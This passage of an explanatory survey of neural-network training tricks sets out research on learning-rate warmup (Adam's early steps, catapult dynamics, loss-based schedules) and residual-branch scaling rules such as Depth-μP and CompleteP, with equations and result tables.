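| 8,192 | Gradual: from 0.1 to 3.2 over five passes | 23.74% |

Each figure is an average over five runs, and with gradual warmup the difference from the small-minibatch baseline is about the size of the random variation. Constant warmup did worse than no warmup because the training error spiked when the rate jumped to 3.2 and never fully recovered. Without warmup, the error on the training pictures was also about two points higher, so the problem was in the optimization, not overfitting. Goyal and colleagues also found that above 8,192 pictures per minibatch the error rose despite the warmup, and above 65,536 training diverged.

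In the same year Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced the Transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. They trained it with the schedule

η_t = d^(−0.5) × min(t^(−0.5), t × 4000^(−1.5)),

where d is the width of the network. The rate climbs in a straight line for 4,000 steps and then falls with the square root of the step number. At a width of 512 it peaks at 0.0007. Their description of the schedule gives no reason for the ramp or for the number 4,000.

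### Adam's first steps

The Transformer's optimizer was Adam, and the first detailed explanation of warmup blamed Adam's bookkeeping. For every parameter, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient g and a running average v of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g  
v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

Common settings are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. Both averages start at zero, which makes them too small at first, so Adam corrects them by dividing m by 1 − β₁ᵗ and v by 1 − β₂ᵗ. It then moves the parameter by η times the corrected m, divided by the square root of the corrected v.

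At Adam's first step, m is 0.1g, and the correction divides it by 0.1 to give g. The correction also turns v from 0.001g² into g². The parameter therefore moves by η × g/|g|, which is either η or −η. With η = 0.001, parameters with gradients of 2, 0.01 and −0.00003 all move by 0.001. Plain gradient descent at the same rate would move them by 0.002, 0.00001 and 0.00000003. So Adam's first step moves every parameter by practically the full learning rate, even if its gradient is close to zero.

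Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Variance of the Adaptive Learning Rate and Beyond*, located the trouble in the statistics. After a few steps v rests on a few gradients, so the step size that Adam derives from it varies wildly, and warmup keeps the steps short until the average is reliable. They built the diagnosis into a variant called rectified Adam, which multiplies each step by a factor computed from the expected variance. *Development of Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) gives the formula:

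r_t = √[ (ρ_t − 4)(ρ_t − 2)ρ_∞ / ((ρ_∞ − 4)(ρ_∞ − 2)ρ_t) ],

with ρ_∞ = 2/(1 − β₂) − 1 and ρ_t = ρ_∞ − 2tβ₂ᵗ/(1 − β₂ᵗ). Roughly, ρ_t counts the gradients that the average effectively contains. With β₂ = 0.999 it is 1 after one step, 98 after 100 steps and never more than 1,999. As long as ρ_t is 4 or less, which covers the first four steps, the method doesn't divide by √v at all and uses m alone.

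Rectified Adam worked on image classification, language modeling and translation. These results are limited support for the diagnosis, because the method also shortens the early steps, and shorter steps might help for some other reason. In reply, Ma and Yarats emphasized the size of the updates and proposed an ordinary linear warmup over 2/(1 − β₂) steps, about 2,000 at the usual setting. *Ranger21* (2021), which describes an optimizer built from several such tricks, used their rule instead of rectified Adam and found that the two behaved similarly.

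Textbooks still give the statistical explanation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says warmup gives v time to become reliable, and recommends warming up for 1 to 5% of a pretraining run. It also says, incorrectly, that Adam's correction makes the first step much smaller than intended. The correction multiplies v by 1,000, but v is only a thousandth of g² at that point, so the first step is full size.

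### Warmup without Adam

Adam's averages cannot be the whole cause, because training with other optimizers can also need warmup. Goyal and colleagues had already used it with minibatch gradient descent with momentum. In *On Layer Normalization in the Transformer Architecture* (2020), Xiong and colleagues trained the original Transformer design with Adam and with plain minibatch gradient descent, and found that it needed warmup with both.

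Xiong and colleagues looked for the cause in the architecture instead. Layer normalization is a relative of batch normalization that rescales the activations of one example at a time. The original Transformer applies it after adding each layer's output to its input, while later designs apply it before the layer, on the branch whose output will be added. According to *Why Do We Need Warm-up?* (Alimisis, Islamov and Lucchi, 2025), Xiong and colleagues traced the need for warmup mainly to the original placement. The placement matters, but it can't be the only cause, because in experiments described below, Transformers that normalize before the layer still tolerated higher learning rates with warmup.

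Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018) located the problem in another way in *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Heuristics*. They trained image classifiers with minibatches and learning rates both 50 times their normal size. Freezing the fully connected layers at the end of the network gave the same stability as a 20-pass warmup. In those networks, then, the instability came from early updates to the last layers. They tried this only on small datasets and left open whether it holds on ImageNet.

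### How a rising rate lowers the sharpness

Adam's averages, the placement of normalization and the last layers could each make an early step too long. Gilmer and colleagues proposed a more general explanation, that warmup moves the network into flatter regions of the loss, where long steps are safe. In *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (2024), Kalra and Barkeshli tested this explanation on fully connected networks, residual networks and Transformers, with and without Adam.

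With plain gradient descent, the learning rate rises during warmup until it crosses the stability threshold, 2 divided by the sharpness. Kalra and Barkeshli describe what happens next with two equations from *Self-Stabilization*. Let x be the displacement along the steepest direction and λ the sharpness. At each step,

x ← (1 − ηλ)x  
λ ← λ + η(d − cx²).

The first equation is the familiar overshooting. In the second, d is the direction in which the sharpness drifts by itself, and c measures how strongly wide swings push it down. Suppose the sharpness is 10, so the threshold is 0.2, and the learning rate has just reached 0.25. With x = 0.1, d = 0 and c = 40, the equations give:

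| Step | Displacement x | Sharpness λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 10.0 |
| 1 | −0.15 | 9.9 |
| 2 | 0.22 | 9.7 |
| 3 | −0.31 | 9.2 |
| 4 | 0.41 | 8.2 |
| 5 | −0.43 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 0.27 | 4.7 |
| 7 | −0.05 | 4.0 |

The swings grow until the sharpness drops below 8, which is 2 divided by 0.25, and then they die out. The sharpness settles near 4, so training is now stable along this direction at any rate up to about 0.5. Researchers call this a catapult. In a real network it appears as a brief spike in the loss and an abrupt fall in the sharpness. If the rate is too far above the threshold, the sharpness doesn't fall fast enough and training fails. A gradual ramp exceeds the threshold by only a little at a time, so the catapults stay mild.

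This would also explain why constant warmup failed for Goyal and colleagues. Five passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.1 lower the sharpness only enough for training to be stable at that rate. The jump to 3.2 then cut the maximum stable sharpness to a thirty-second of its former value in a single step.

The pattern of catapults depends on the initialization, which determines the sign of d. Some networks start in a flat region and naturally become sharper. They include standard Transformers, whose normalization layers keep the initial outputs small, and networks that follow the theory of very wide networks. Their rising sharpness lowers the threshold while the learning rate rises. Once the two meet, the network goes through one catapult after another for the rest of the warmup, and the rate stays close to the threshold. Other networks, such as residual networks with the standard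 initialization, start in a sharp region and flatten by themselves. This raises the threshold, so the learning rate has to catch up with it, and the network goes through only a few separate catapults. With a long enough warmup there may be none, because the natural flattening keeps the threshold above the learning rate.

Kalra and Barkeshli then varied the target rate and the length of the warmup independently, in runs of up to 100,000 steps. Longer warmup let networks train at higher target rates. Except near the rates where training failed, accuracy depended mostly on the target rate and little on the length of the warmup. Networks that started out sharp reached their best accuracy only with warmup. Some that started out flat reached the same best accuracy without it, and for them warmup only widened the range of target rates that worked. Batch normalization also widens that range.

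### A change to Adam

With Adam, the relevant sharpness is the value after dividing by Adam's scaling. A parameter whose first gradient is near zero has a tiny divisor, so its rescaled curvature is very large. Kalra and Barkeshli measured a starting sharpness of around a million in a fully connected network with the standard initialization. At a learning rate of 0.001 the threshold is about 38,000, so a run without warmup starts at about 26 times the threshold. Even a network with low sharpness before rescaling started at around 100,000.

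The rescaled sharpness started high even though these gradients were computed on the full dataset, with no sampling noise for an average to smooth out. This contradicts the claim that Adam has simply seen too few examples. Adam also recovers badly from a catapult. When the gradients spike, v becomes large and stays large for hundreds of steps, so the parameters barely move.

This diagnosis led to a small change, GI-Adam, which starts v at the square of the first gradient instead of at zero. The average then needs no correction, but keeping the usual one divides the first v by 0.001, which shrinks the first step to √0.001, or about 3%, of the learning rate. Without the correction, the first step would again have the full size. At step t, the factor is √(1 − β₂ᵗ), which acts as a warmup that needs no tuning. GI-Adam consistently beat standard Adam and did at least as well as rectified Adam.

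Three different lines of reasoning have thus led to three ramps of much the same kind. With β₂ = 0.999, they multiply Adam's step by these factors:

| Step | Rectified Adam | Ma and Yarats's rule | GI-Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2% | 0.25% | 7% |
| 100 | 22% | 5% | 31% |
| 1,000 | 65% | 50% | 80% |
| 2,000 | 83% | 100% | 93% |

The success of any one of them is therefore poor evidence for the reasoning behind it. An experiment by Kalra and Barkeshli separates the explanations better. They started v at random values with the same overall size as the squared gradients. Training improved, even though random values contain no statistics about any particular parameter's gradient. The improvement came from a larger divisor, whether or not it was accurate.

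### Curvature that falls with the loss

None of this proves that a rising rate is better than a well-chosen constant one. Optimization theory traditionally assumes a single upper limit on the curvature everywhere, and under that assumption there is no reason to start low. Alimisis and colleagues replaced it with a limit that depends on the loss f:

curvature ≤ H₀ + H₁ × (f − f*),

where f* is the lowest achievable loss and f − f* is the loss gap. They proved that this holds for several simple networks, including a Transformer with one attention layer, if the weights meet certain conditions. They also measured it in language models of 70 to 410 million parameters. Early in training, the estimated curvature fell roughly in a straight line with the loss.

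Over a whole run, the sharpness first falls, then rises, and finally hovers around the threshold, the behavior Cohen and colleagues described. A network with two weights, u and v, and loss (1 − uv)² produces the first two phases if both weights start at the same value near zero. The sharpness begins near 2, falls to 1 when uv reaches one half, and climbs to 4 at the minimum, where uv = 1. In the 70-million-parameter model, the sharpness switched from falling to rising at the same loss whatever the learning rate or initialization. The theory describes the falling phase, which covered about 20% of the total reduction in loss.

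If curvature limits the safe step, and the loss gap limits curvature, the learning rate should be

η = 1 / (10H₀ + 20H₁(f − f*)).

With H₀ = 1 and H₁ = 10, the learning rate is 0.0007 at a gap of 7, 0.005 at a gap of 1, and close to 0.1 when the gap is almost zero. The rate rises because the loss falls, so no preset warmup schedule is needed.

Alimisis and colleagues proved that gradient descent needs fewer steps with this schedule than with a fixed rate when the initial loss is high. A fixed rate has to be small enough for the worst curvature, which occurs at the start, and it stays that small for the whole run. The number of steps therefore includes a term that contains H₁ and grows in inverse proportion to the acceptable error. With the schedule, the H₁ term doesn't depend on the acceptable error, and only the H₀ term grows as that error shrinks. The proof assumes that the gradient points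 roughly toward the nearest minimum, or a comparable condition. For a loss of arbitrary shape, the schedule reduces the number of steps by at most a constant factor. The proof does not cover Adam.

They used a simpler version in their experiments, which divides the peak rate by f/C whenever the loss f is above a threshold C. A language model that guesses evenly among 50,000 words has a loss of 10.8, so with C = 4 it starts at 37% of the peak rate and reaches the peak when its loss falls to 4. In all three language models and in an image model, this version did about as well as a tuned linear warmup, and both did better than no warmup. The simpler version doesn't reduce the tuning, because someone still has to choose C.

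Liu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis on how Learning Rate Warmup Accelerates Convergence*, developed a similar theory at the same time, using a power of the loss gap instead of the gap itself. In special cases they proved a speed-up proportional to the number of steps, but the gain in practice was much smaller. An 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 reached 85.89% accuracy with their schedule, 85.77% with linear warmup and 85.62% with no warmup, with a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. All three runs used the same target rate, so the comparison doesn't test the higher rates that warmup makes possible.

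*Where Does Warm-Up Come From?* (Riabinin, Veprikov and colleagues, 2026) found that the straight-line limit breaks down over a full run and that a quadratic fits better. This matters for optimizers such as Muon and Lion, which fix the length of each step regardless of the size of the gradient. Their best learning rate is proportional to the gap divided by the curvature limit. With a straight-line limit, that rate only declines as the gap shrinks, so the theory predicts no warmup. With a limit of 1 + gap², the rate rises from 0.19 at a gap of 5 to 0.5 at a gap of 1, then falls to 0.19 at a gap of 0.2, so one formula produces both warmup and the later decay. Adam's first step also has a fixed length, which is a reason for caution in applying the straight-line theory to it.

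### How long the warmup should last

In *Balancing Early Performance Sacrifices with Long-Term Gains*, Topollai and Choromanska (2026) trained language models of 60, 100 and 350 million parameters for 128,000 steps. The best runs spent between 23 and 39% of those steps warming up. Much shorter warmups were often enough to avoid failure, but runs with longer warmups started out worse and ended up better. This conflicts with the accounts above, which treat warmup as a way to get through a dangerous early phase and imply that extra warmup should hardly matter.

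Their explanation works even if the loss is a simple bowl with fixed curvature. In a direction with curvature 10, a learning rate of 0.195 is just below the threshold of 0.2. Each step multiplies the displacement by −0.95, so the error switches sides and shrinks slowly. At a rate of 0.1 the multiplier is zero, and a single step removes the error. A ramp from 0 to 0.195 passes through the rates near 0.1 that shrink the error quickly, and a long ramp spends more steps there. However, progress in the flat directions is slower at every rate below the peak. A long warmup becomes more worthwhile as the peak rate rises and the run gets longer.

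To test this, they fitted a formula to three short runs and predicted the best warmup for runs of a million steps.

| Peak learning rate | Loss after a 1,000-step warmup | Predicted best warmup | Loss with that warmup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 3.311 | 1,200 steps | 3.312 |
| 0.002 | 3.402 | 160,000 steps | 3.336 |
| 0.005 | 3.322 | 393,000 steps | 3.303 |

The predictions worked well, but the practical gain is modest. A short warmup with the best of these peak rates reaches 3.311, compared with 3.303 for the long warmup. Kalra and Barkeshli's finding that warmup length makes little difference is therefore less wrong than it appears from the third column.

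Topollai and Choromanska also found that, at a given peak rate, smaller minibatches need a longer warmup to avoid failure. Warmup became popular as a remedy for trouble with large minibatches, but Goyal and colleagues had raised the learning rate along with the minibatch size, and the higher rate apparently caused the trouble.

### Rival explanations, and life without warmup

Most of these explanations are compatible. Adam's full-size first steps, badly placed normalization, sensitive last layers and a sharp initialization may each make an early step too long for the curvature it meets, and networks and optimizers differ in which of these they have. The evidence is least favorable to the claim that warmup works by making Adam's averages accurate, because the problem persists without sampling noise and using random values for the averages relieves it. Topollai and Choromanska describe a separate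 mechanism that works even if the sharpness never changes. Nobody has yet measured how much each cause contributes in one large model.

If warmup compensates for particular defects, removing them should make it unnecessary, and sometimes it does. Kalra and Barkeshli estimate the threshold at the start of training with about ten trial evaluations of the loss. Runs with a target rate below that threshold can skip warmup, and others can start the ramp there instead of at zero. *Taming Curvature* (2026) trains a language model without its 2,000-step warmup, instead starting with a shallow network and adding layers during training. This version learned equally well and was more stable, though it still uses a ramp, in depth instead of learning rate. Riabinin and colleagues kept the warmup but used the loss to set its length, which matched or beat the best hand-tuned length in every setting they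 tried. Their method needs an estimate of the final loss. In one test, any guess from 3.0 to 4.0 worked, while 0 or 5 did noticeably worse.

According to Alimisis and colleagues, limiting the size of each update reduces the need for warmup but doesn't remove it. Riabinin and colleagues point out that even optimizers meant to eliminate learning-rate schedules still rely on warmup.

The theory of very wide networks lets engineers tune a learning rate on a small model and reuse it on a wider one. Warmup does not appear in the theory's derivation, yet *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) reports that this reuse was unreliable with a warmup of 1 to 5% of the run and more consistent at 10%. *Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) found that an extra, exponentially rising warmup can sometimes replace the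 theory's rule for scaling the learning rate, while a long linear warmup did not always do so. Dropping warmup is therefore a poor default, though it is possible for someone who has checked the particular network, optimizer and target learning rate.

### Warmup on the five levels

| Level | 2017 | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Replicated | In image classifiers and translation | Yes, across the field | Yes |
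| Bounded | In part: it fails with very large minibatches | In part | In large part: flat initializations and low target rates can do without it |
| Explained | A plausible argument, not tested separately | Several rival accounts | Largely for the tolerance of higher rates, partly for the best length |
| Derivable | No | A rule of thumb for Adam | The shape, under simplifying assumptions; the length, no |

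Goyal and colleagues' early explanation of warmup, that the network changes too fast at first, was vague. Later work made it more precise, whereas the early explanation of batch normalization was refuted. The first explanation of warmup to fail was the more technical one about Adam, which came with a working method and a formula.

The entry for derivability is the most generous. The theories of 2025 and 2026 yield a ramp that wasn't built into them, but they depend on H₀, H₁ and f*, which are unknown before training, so practitioners substitute tuned or estimated values. Topollai and Choromanska's formula predicts the ramp's length well only after being fitted to three runs with the same model and peak learning rate.

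## Why does shrinking each layer's contribution help very deep networks?

Theory provides more guidance on branch scaling, a trick that limits how much each layer changes its input, than on warmup. It gives more than one formula for how much to scale, and researchers have disagreed since 2023 about which is right.

### The branch and its multiplier

In the early 2010s, networks with more than a few dozen layers often did worse than shallower ones even on their training data, as Yang, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Tensor Programs VI*, recall. Residual networks, which He, Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2015, partly solved this problem. Each layer adds something to its input instead of replacing it:

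h ← h + cF(h).

Here h is the list of activations that runs through the whole network, often called the residual stream. F is the residual branch, which may hold one layer or a short stack of layers, and c is the branch multiplier. The original design had no multiplier, which is equivalent to c = 1. If F returns zero, h passes through unchanged, so an extra layer need not make the network worse.

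Small multipliers were first used to fix a training failure. In 2016, the widest versions of Inception-ResNet, an image classifier, began producing only zeros near the output early in training. Lowering the learning rate or adding more batch normalization didn't prevent this, but multiplying each branch's output by a constant between 0.1 and 0.3 did. The designers found that range by trial and gave no derivation for it.

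Several later methods shrink the branch in other ways:

| Method | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Fixup | Starts the branch with smaller weights, by an amount that depends on the depth |
| SkipInit | Gives each branch one learnable multiplier that starts at zero or a small value |
| ReZero | Does the same, always starting at zero, and removes layer normalization |
| LayerScale | Gives each channel of a branch its own learnable multiplier, which starts near zero |
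| DeepNorm | Enlarges h instead of shrinking F(h), then normalizes the sum, and starts with smaller weights |

### How fast the activations grow

Before training, the weights are random. A branch is as likely to raise an activation as to lower it, whatever the activation's present value, so the variance of the sum is the variance of h plus the variance of cF(h). Suppose that F by itself preserves variance. The branch then adds c² times the current variance, and every layer multiplies the variance by 1 + c². For 64 layers and a starting variance of 1:

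| Multiplier c | Growth per layer | Variance after 64 layers | Typical size of an activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2⁶⁴, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 4.3 billion |
| 1/√64 = 1/8 | 1.016 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 1/64 | 1.0002 | 1.02 | 1.01 |

With L layers and c = 1/√L, the final variance is (1 + 1/L)ᴸ, which stays below 2.72 however large L becomes. A fixed c gives no such bound. With c = 0.1, for example, the variance is only 1.9 after 64 layers but about 21,000 after 1,000.

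This calculation sets an upper limit on c but no lower limit. A multiplier of 1/64 is safer than 1/8, and a multiplier of zero is perfectly stable, although if it stayed at zero, the branches would contribute nothing to the network's output. Choosing among the safe values requires an argument about training.

### What batch normalization had been doing

Most residual networks trained well with c = 1, which the first row of the table seems to rule out. *Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* (De and Smith, 2020) explains that batch normalization inside their branches made this possible. It rescales the branch's input to a variance of 1, so the branch adds about 1 to the stream's variance, however large the stream has become. The variance therefore grows linearly, from 1 to about 65 after 64 layers.

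The 64th branch receives a stream with a variance of 64, which batch normalization divides by its standard deviation, 8. The branch's output makes up 1/65 of the variance of the sum, while the first branch's output makes up half. In a network with d branches, a typical branch is therefore smaller than the stream by a factor of about √d. Batch normalization had already been shrinking the branches, although Ioffe and Szegedy had proposed it for an unrelated reason.

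If normalization makes deep residual networks trainable by shrinking each layer's contribution, a multiplier alone should be able to replace it. De and Smith tested this with SkipInit on CIFAR-10 images, tuning the learning rate separately for each version and depth.

| Version | 16 layers | 100 layers | 1,000 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batch normalization | 93.5% | 94.7% | 94.6% |
| No normalization, c starts at 1 | 93.0% | fails | fails |
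| No normalization, c starts at 1/√d | 93.0% | 94.2% | 94.2% |
| No normalization, c starts at 0 | 93.3% | 94.2% | 94.3% |
| No normalization, each sum divided by √2 | 92.4% | 88.9% | fails |

In the bottom row, dividing every sum by √2 cancels the doubling exactly, so the activations keep the same size at any depth, but the 1,000-layer network still doesn't train. Variance growth therefore can't be the only problem. Half of the variance after each block comes from that block's own branch, so after 20 blocks only about a millionth comes from the original input. Each block has to pass its input on nearly unchanged, as well as keep it at a reasonable size. Very deep networks also failed to train when De and Smith moved the normalization layers from the branch to the main path, where they control the size of the activations but don't shrink the branch relative to the main path.

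These results narrow Bjorck and colleagues' earlier conclusion that batch normalization helps by permitting larger learning rates. Their tests used a 110-layer residual network, whose branches would be far too large without normalization. De and Smith compared 16-layer networks over a wide range of minibatch sizes. With small minibatches, the best learning rate was similar with and without normalization, and far below the largest stable one, but the normalized network was still more accurate. Larger learning rates helped only with large minibatches. In the 100-layer network, SkipInit starting at 1/√d had the same best learning rate as batch normalization, 0.5, so small branches are enough to allow larger learning rates. They don't explain all of batch normalization's benefit, since it was still about half a point more accurate on unseen pictures.

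### Contributions that cancel and updates that don't

De and Smith's analysis covers a network before training, when the branches have unrelated random weights and their contributions partly cancel. Training adjusts all the branches to lower the same loss, so the changes they make to the stream tend to point the same way and add up in full.

Yang and colleagues based a rule on this difference. With 64 layers, independent contributions of size 1/8 add up to √64 × 1/8 = 1, which is why a multiplier of 1/√L suits the initial weights. The changes from a training step add up to 64 times a single change, so each layer may change the stream by only about 1/64. The multiplier already provides a factor of 1/8, and the changes to the weights must provide the other by shrinking as 1/√L. With Adam, whose step length hardly depends on the size of the gradient, the learning rate must therefore shrink as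 1/√L. With plain gradient descent it can stay the same, because the gradient already contains the multiplier.

Yang and colleagues call this rule Depth-μP, after μP, the corresponding rules for width. It specifies how the multiplier and the learning rate should change with depth, but someone still has to tune a constant in each on a shallow network.

Several multipliers besides 1/√L keep a deep network stable. If the multiplier scales as L^(−α) and the weight updates scale as L^(−γ), a stable start requires α to be at least 1/2, and keeping the effect of the updates from exploding or vanishing requires α + γ = 1. Any α from 1/2 to 1 meets both conditions. Yang and colleagues chose among these values by adding a requirement they call feature diversity. When α is above 1/2, neighboring layers compute nearly the same thing, and for branches with a single weight layer, only 1/2 avoids this.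 According to their theory, the absolute value also gives the most diversity within a common family of nonlinearities, and networks that used it did perform better.

Yao, Wu and Gao (2025) later strengthened the theoretical case for the rule in *Feature Learning Dynamics in Infinite-Depth Neural Networks*. They proved that, for one-layer branches and under some technical assumptions, training under 1/√L approaches a well-defined limit as the network gets deeper, with an error proportional to 1/L. They also found a case where 1/√L is too large. If the nonlinearity comes after the weights and never returns a negative number, as with the common ReLU function, the branches can only add to the stream, so their contributions don't cancel and the activations can diverge with depth.

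The main test of all these rules is whether the best learning rate stays the same as depth grows. Researchers train networks of several depths, each at several learning rates, and find the rate that gives the lowest loss at each depth. If that rate is the same at 2 layers and at 100, engineers can tune the small network and reuse the result on the deep one, which is called hyperparameter transfer. Yang and colleagues found such transfer when each branch had one layer, and they trained networks with thousands of blocks. But a Transformer's branches have several layers, and the team concluded that no rule of this kind could give both diversity and transfer in such networks.

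### Branches with more than one layer

Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025) disputed that conclusion in *Don't be lazy*. They argued for a multiplier of 1/L, combined with an Adam learning rate that doesn't depend on depth, and called the recipe CompleteP.

Their argument starts from a branch with two weights, F(h) = w₂w₁h. If a training step changes the weights by Δw₁ and Δw₂, the output of the branch changes by

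c(w₂Δw₁ + w₁Δw₂ + Δw₁Δw₂)h.

The last term is the joint effect of changing both weights, and a one-layer branch has no such term. Suppose that h and both weights are about 1, and look only at how the terms shrink with depth:

| Rule, at 64 layers | c | Weight change | Effect of changing one weight | Joint effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/√L | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/64 | 1/512 |
| 1/L | 1/64 | 1 | 1/64 | 1/64 |

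Both rules limit the total change in the stream. Under 1/√L, however, the joint effect shrinks relative to the effect of changing one weight as the network gets deeper, from 71% as large at 2 layers to 12.5% at 64. The output of a deep network's branch then depends almost linearly on changes in its weights, which Dey and colleagues call lazy. A shallow network isn't lazy, so there is little reason to expect its best learning rate to suit a deep one.

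In language models with 2 to 128 layers, only the 1/L rule kept the best learning rate in place. Dey and colleagues then compared the rules at a larger size, about 1.5 billion parameters without the word embeddings, using settings tuned for two layers:

| Rule for the branch | Loss with 32 layers | Loss with 179 layers |
|---|---|---|
| No scaling with depth | 2.302 | 2.386 |
| 1/√L | 2.326 | 2.417 |
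| 1/L | 2.286 | 2.330 |

Scaling each layer's contribution by 1/L reaches the same loss as the unscaled model with an estimated 11.8% less computation at 32 layers and 34.4% less at 179. These percentages come from a curve fitted to models of only three sizes. The 1/√L rule did worse than no depth scaling. The 1/L rule reduced the penalty for choosing the deeper shape, but the narrow 179-layer model was still worse than the wider 32-layer model under every rule.

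In 2026 a further analysis found a place for both exponents. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Condition for μP under Width-Depth Scaling*, require every kind of update to contribute as much as stability allows, which is 1/L per branch. Write W₁ and W₂ for the sizes of a branch's weights and D₁ and D₂ for the sizes of their changes. The requirement is then

cD₂W₁ = cW₂D₁ = cD₂D₁ = 1/L, up to constant factors.

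Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives cW₁W₂ = 1/L. If the initial weights have a size of about 1, the multiplier has to be 1/L. With a single layer in the branch, the joint term D₂D₁ disappears, and any multiplier up to 1/√L is allowed. Branches with three or four layers need the same multiplier as branches with two. On this account, Yang and colleagues had a correct rule for one-layer branches, and Dey and colleagues had the right one for Transformers. This fits Zheng and colleagues' experiments on small language models, where the 1/L rule was stable and kept the best learning rate unchanged, while the 1/√L rule often failed to.

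The derivation needs only school algebra once the requirement is assumed, but the result depends largely on that requirement. Nobody has proved that a network learns best when every update term is as large as possible. In 2023, feature diversity seemed an equally reasonable aim, and it led to the other exponent.

### Using the same layers repeatedly

A looped Transformer runs its input through the same stack of layers several times, which makes it deeper without adding parameters. Eight passes through a 48-layer stack amount to 384 layers of computation, but Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Loop-μP* that setting L = 384 in a 1/√L multiplier is a mistake.

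Distinct layers start with independent weights. A repeated layer has the same weights on every pass and pushes the stream in a similar direction each time, so its contributions pile up instead of partly canceling. For the simplest case, one linear layer in a very wide network that repeats it N times, the variance is no longer (1 + c²)ᴺ. It is the sum, over every number m of passes from 0 to N, of

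(number of ways to choose m of the N passes)² × c²ᵐ.

With 64 passes and c = 1/8, this comes to about 400,000, compared with 2.7 for 64 independent layers. With 64 passes and c = 1/64, it falls to 2.3. Wang and colleagues conclude that the multiplier must include a factor of 1/N for the loops and that the learning rate shouldn't depend on N.

Experiments tested this on language models with N = 1, 2, 4 and 8 loops. With the factor 1/N, the best learning rate was 0.00125 for every number of loops. Without a loop factor, it fell to 0.00075 at eight loops. With a factor that shrinks too fast, 1/N^1.5, the theory predicts that the best rate rises with the square root of N, to about 0.0035 at eight loops. The best rate in the sweep was 0.003. The theory thus predicted the direction and rough size of the shift in learning rate caused by a wrong factor, which is more than any explanation of batch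 normalization has done.

For the number of distinct layers, however, the same recipe uses 1/√L, even though Zheng and colleagues require 1/L for branches of this kind. The same base learning rate was still best at 12, 24 and 48 layers. That range is only fourfold, compared with 64-fold for Dey and colleagues, so a slow drift in the best learning rate could have gone unnoticed. But Wang and colleagues also report that two later papers found transfer under both exponents, with slightly lower loss for 1/√L in two settings.

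### Results that don't fit

Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, derive 1/L by a different argument that doesn't depend on what the branch contains. The stream can pass through each branch or skip it, so a network with 64 branches has 2⁶⁴ paths. Of these, 64 pass through exactly one branch and 2,016 through exactly two. Multiplying each branch's output by 1/64 turns the sum over the one-branch paths into an average and gives the two-branch paths a total weight of 2,016/4,096, or about 0.49. With a multiplier of 1/L, the total weight stays bounded at any depth.

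In Dherin and Munn's experiments, a multiplier of 1/L let them train networks with thousands of layers without normalization, but accuracy on unseen data was lower than with normalization. A multiplier of 1/√L recovered much of the difference, and sometimes all of it. They advise tuning the multiplier, starting near 1/√L. Their derivation counts paths as if they all pushed in the same direction, which overstates the growth when the weights are random. This may be why it gives 1/L, a smaller multiplier than their networks needed.

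In other networks the multiplier hardly seems to matter. Filatov, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Scaling Needs Optimal Norm*, trained language models with 2, 16 and 64 layers, with and without branch scaling. The best learning rate stayed near 0.25 in every version. At 64 layers, the lowest loss was 3.67 with a 1/L multiplier and 3.60 without one. The version that reached 3.60 started with smaller output weights in its branches, a mild form of branch scaling. But a version with no depth adjustment reached 3.62.

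Those networks differ from Dey and colleagues' in ways that probably matter. Filatov and colleagues normalize the input to every linear layer, while standard Transformers do so only at the start of each branch, and their optimizer directly controls the size of each weight update. The runs also lasted only 2,048 steps, and the learning rates in the sweep were a factor of two apart. The result doesn't refute the 1/L rule, but it shows that stable learning rates across depth can come from other parts of the design. Finding them in a network with branch scaling is therefore weak evidence that the scaling is responsible.

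A trainable deep network may also make poor use of its depth. In *DepthBench*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared ten designs for the residual connection in language models with about 400 million parameters. They kept the total size nearly fixed, so deeper models were narrower, and tuned the learning rate for each design. In the standard design, which normalizes the input to each branch, the loss rose from 2.759 at 16 layers to 2.782 at 32. DeepNorm and LayerNorm Scaling, which divides the input to the ℓth branch by √ℓ, also gained little or nothing in the deepest models.

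Two designs that change the connection itself did gain. Hyper-Connections, which keeps several parallel streams and learns how to mix them, went from 2.729 to 2.699. Full AttnRes, which lets every layer draw on the outputs of all earlier layers, went from 2.751 to 2.718. Both continued to improve up to 70 layers. The advantage was less regular at larger sizes, and at 1.6 billion parameters Hyper-Connections no longer improved clearly with depth. The benchmark didn't include the 1/L rule, so how it would have ranked is unknown.

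Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, attribute this poor use of depth to the growth of the residual stream. An update of length 1, at right angles to the stream, turns a stream of length 1 by 45 degrees but a stream of length 8 by only 7 degrees. A late layer could compensate with a larger output, but that requires larger weights, which weight decay discourages. Normalization also removes the stream's length from the layer's input. In trained networks, people can often remove late layers with little effect on the results.

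This is the same growth that De and Smith credited with making deep networks trainable. The two accounts are compatible because a branch that must be small at the start of training can grow later. Figliolia and Millidge argue that methods such as DeepNorm, ReZero and LayerScale help at the start but don't control how much a layer changes the stream later in training. Their design scales each update to the stream's current length and removes the component parallel to the stream. It outperformed standard Transformers, by a larger margin in deeper models. If they are right, late branches in a trained network work best when they are larger relative to the stream than standard designs allow, and analyzing the first few training steps can't reveal the best size.

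### Branch scaling on the five levels

| Level | 2016 | 2020 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Replicated | In a few image classifiers | Yes, in several forms | Yes for trainability; results on the best exponent conflict |
| Bounded | Barely | In part: full-size branches fail at 100 layers without normalization | In large part: loops and one-sided nonlinearities need smaller multipliers |
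| Explained | No | Largely, for the start of training | Largely for trainability; only in part for the final loss |
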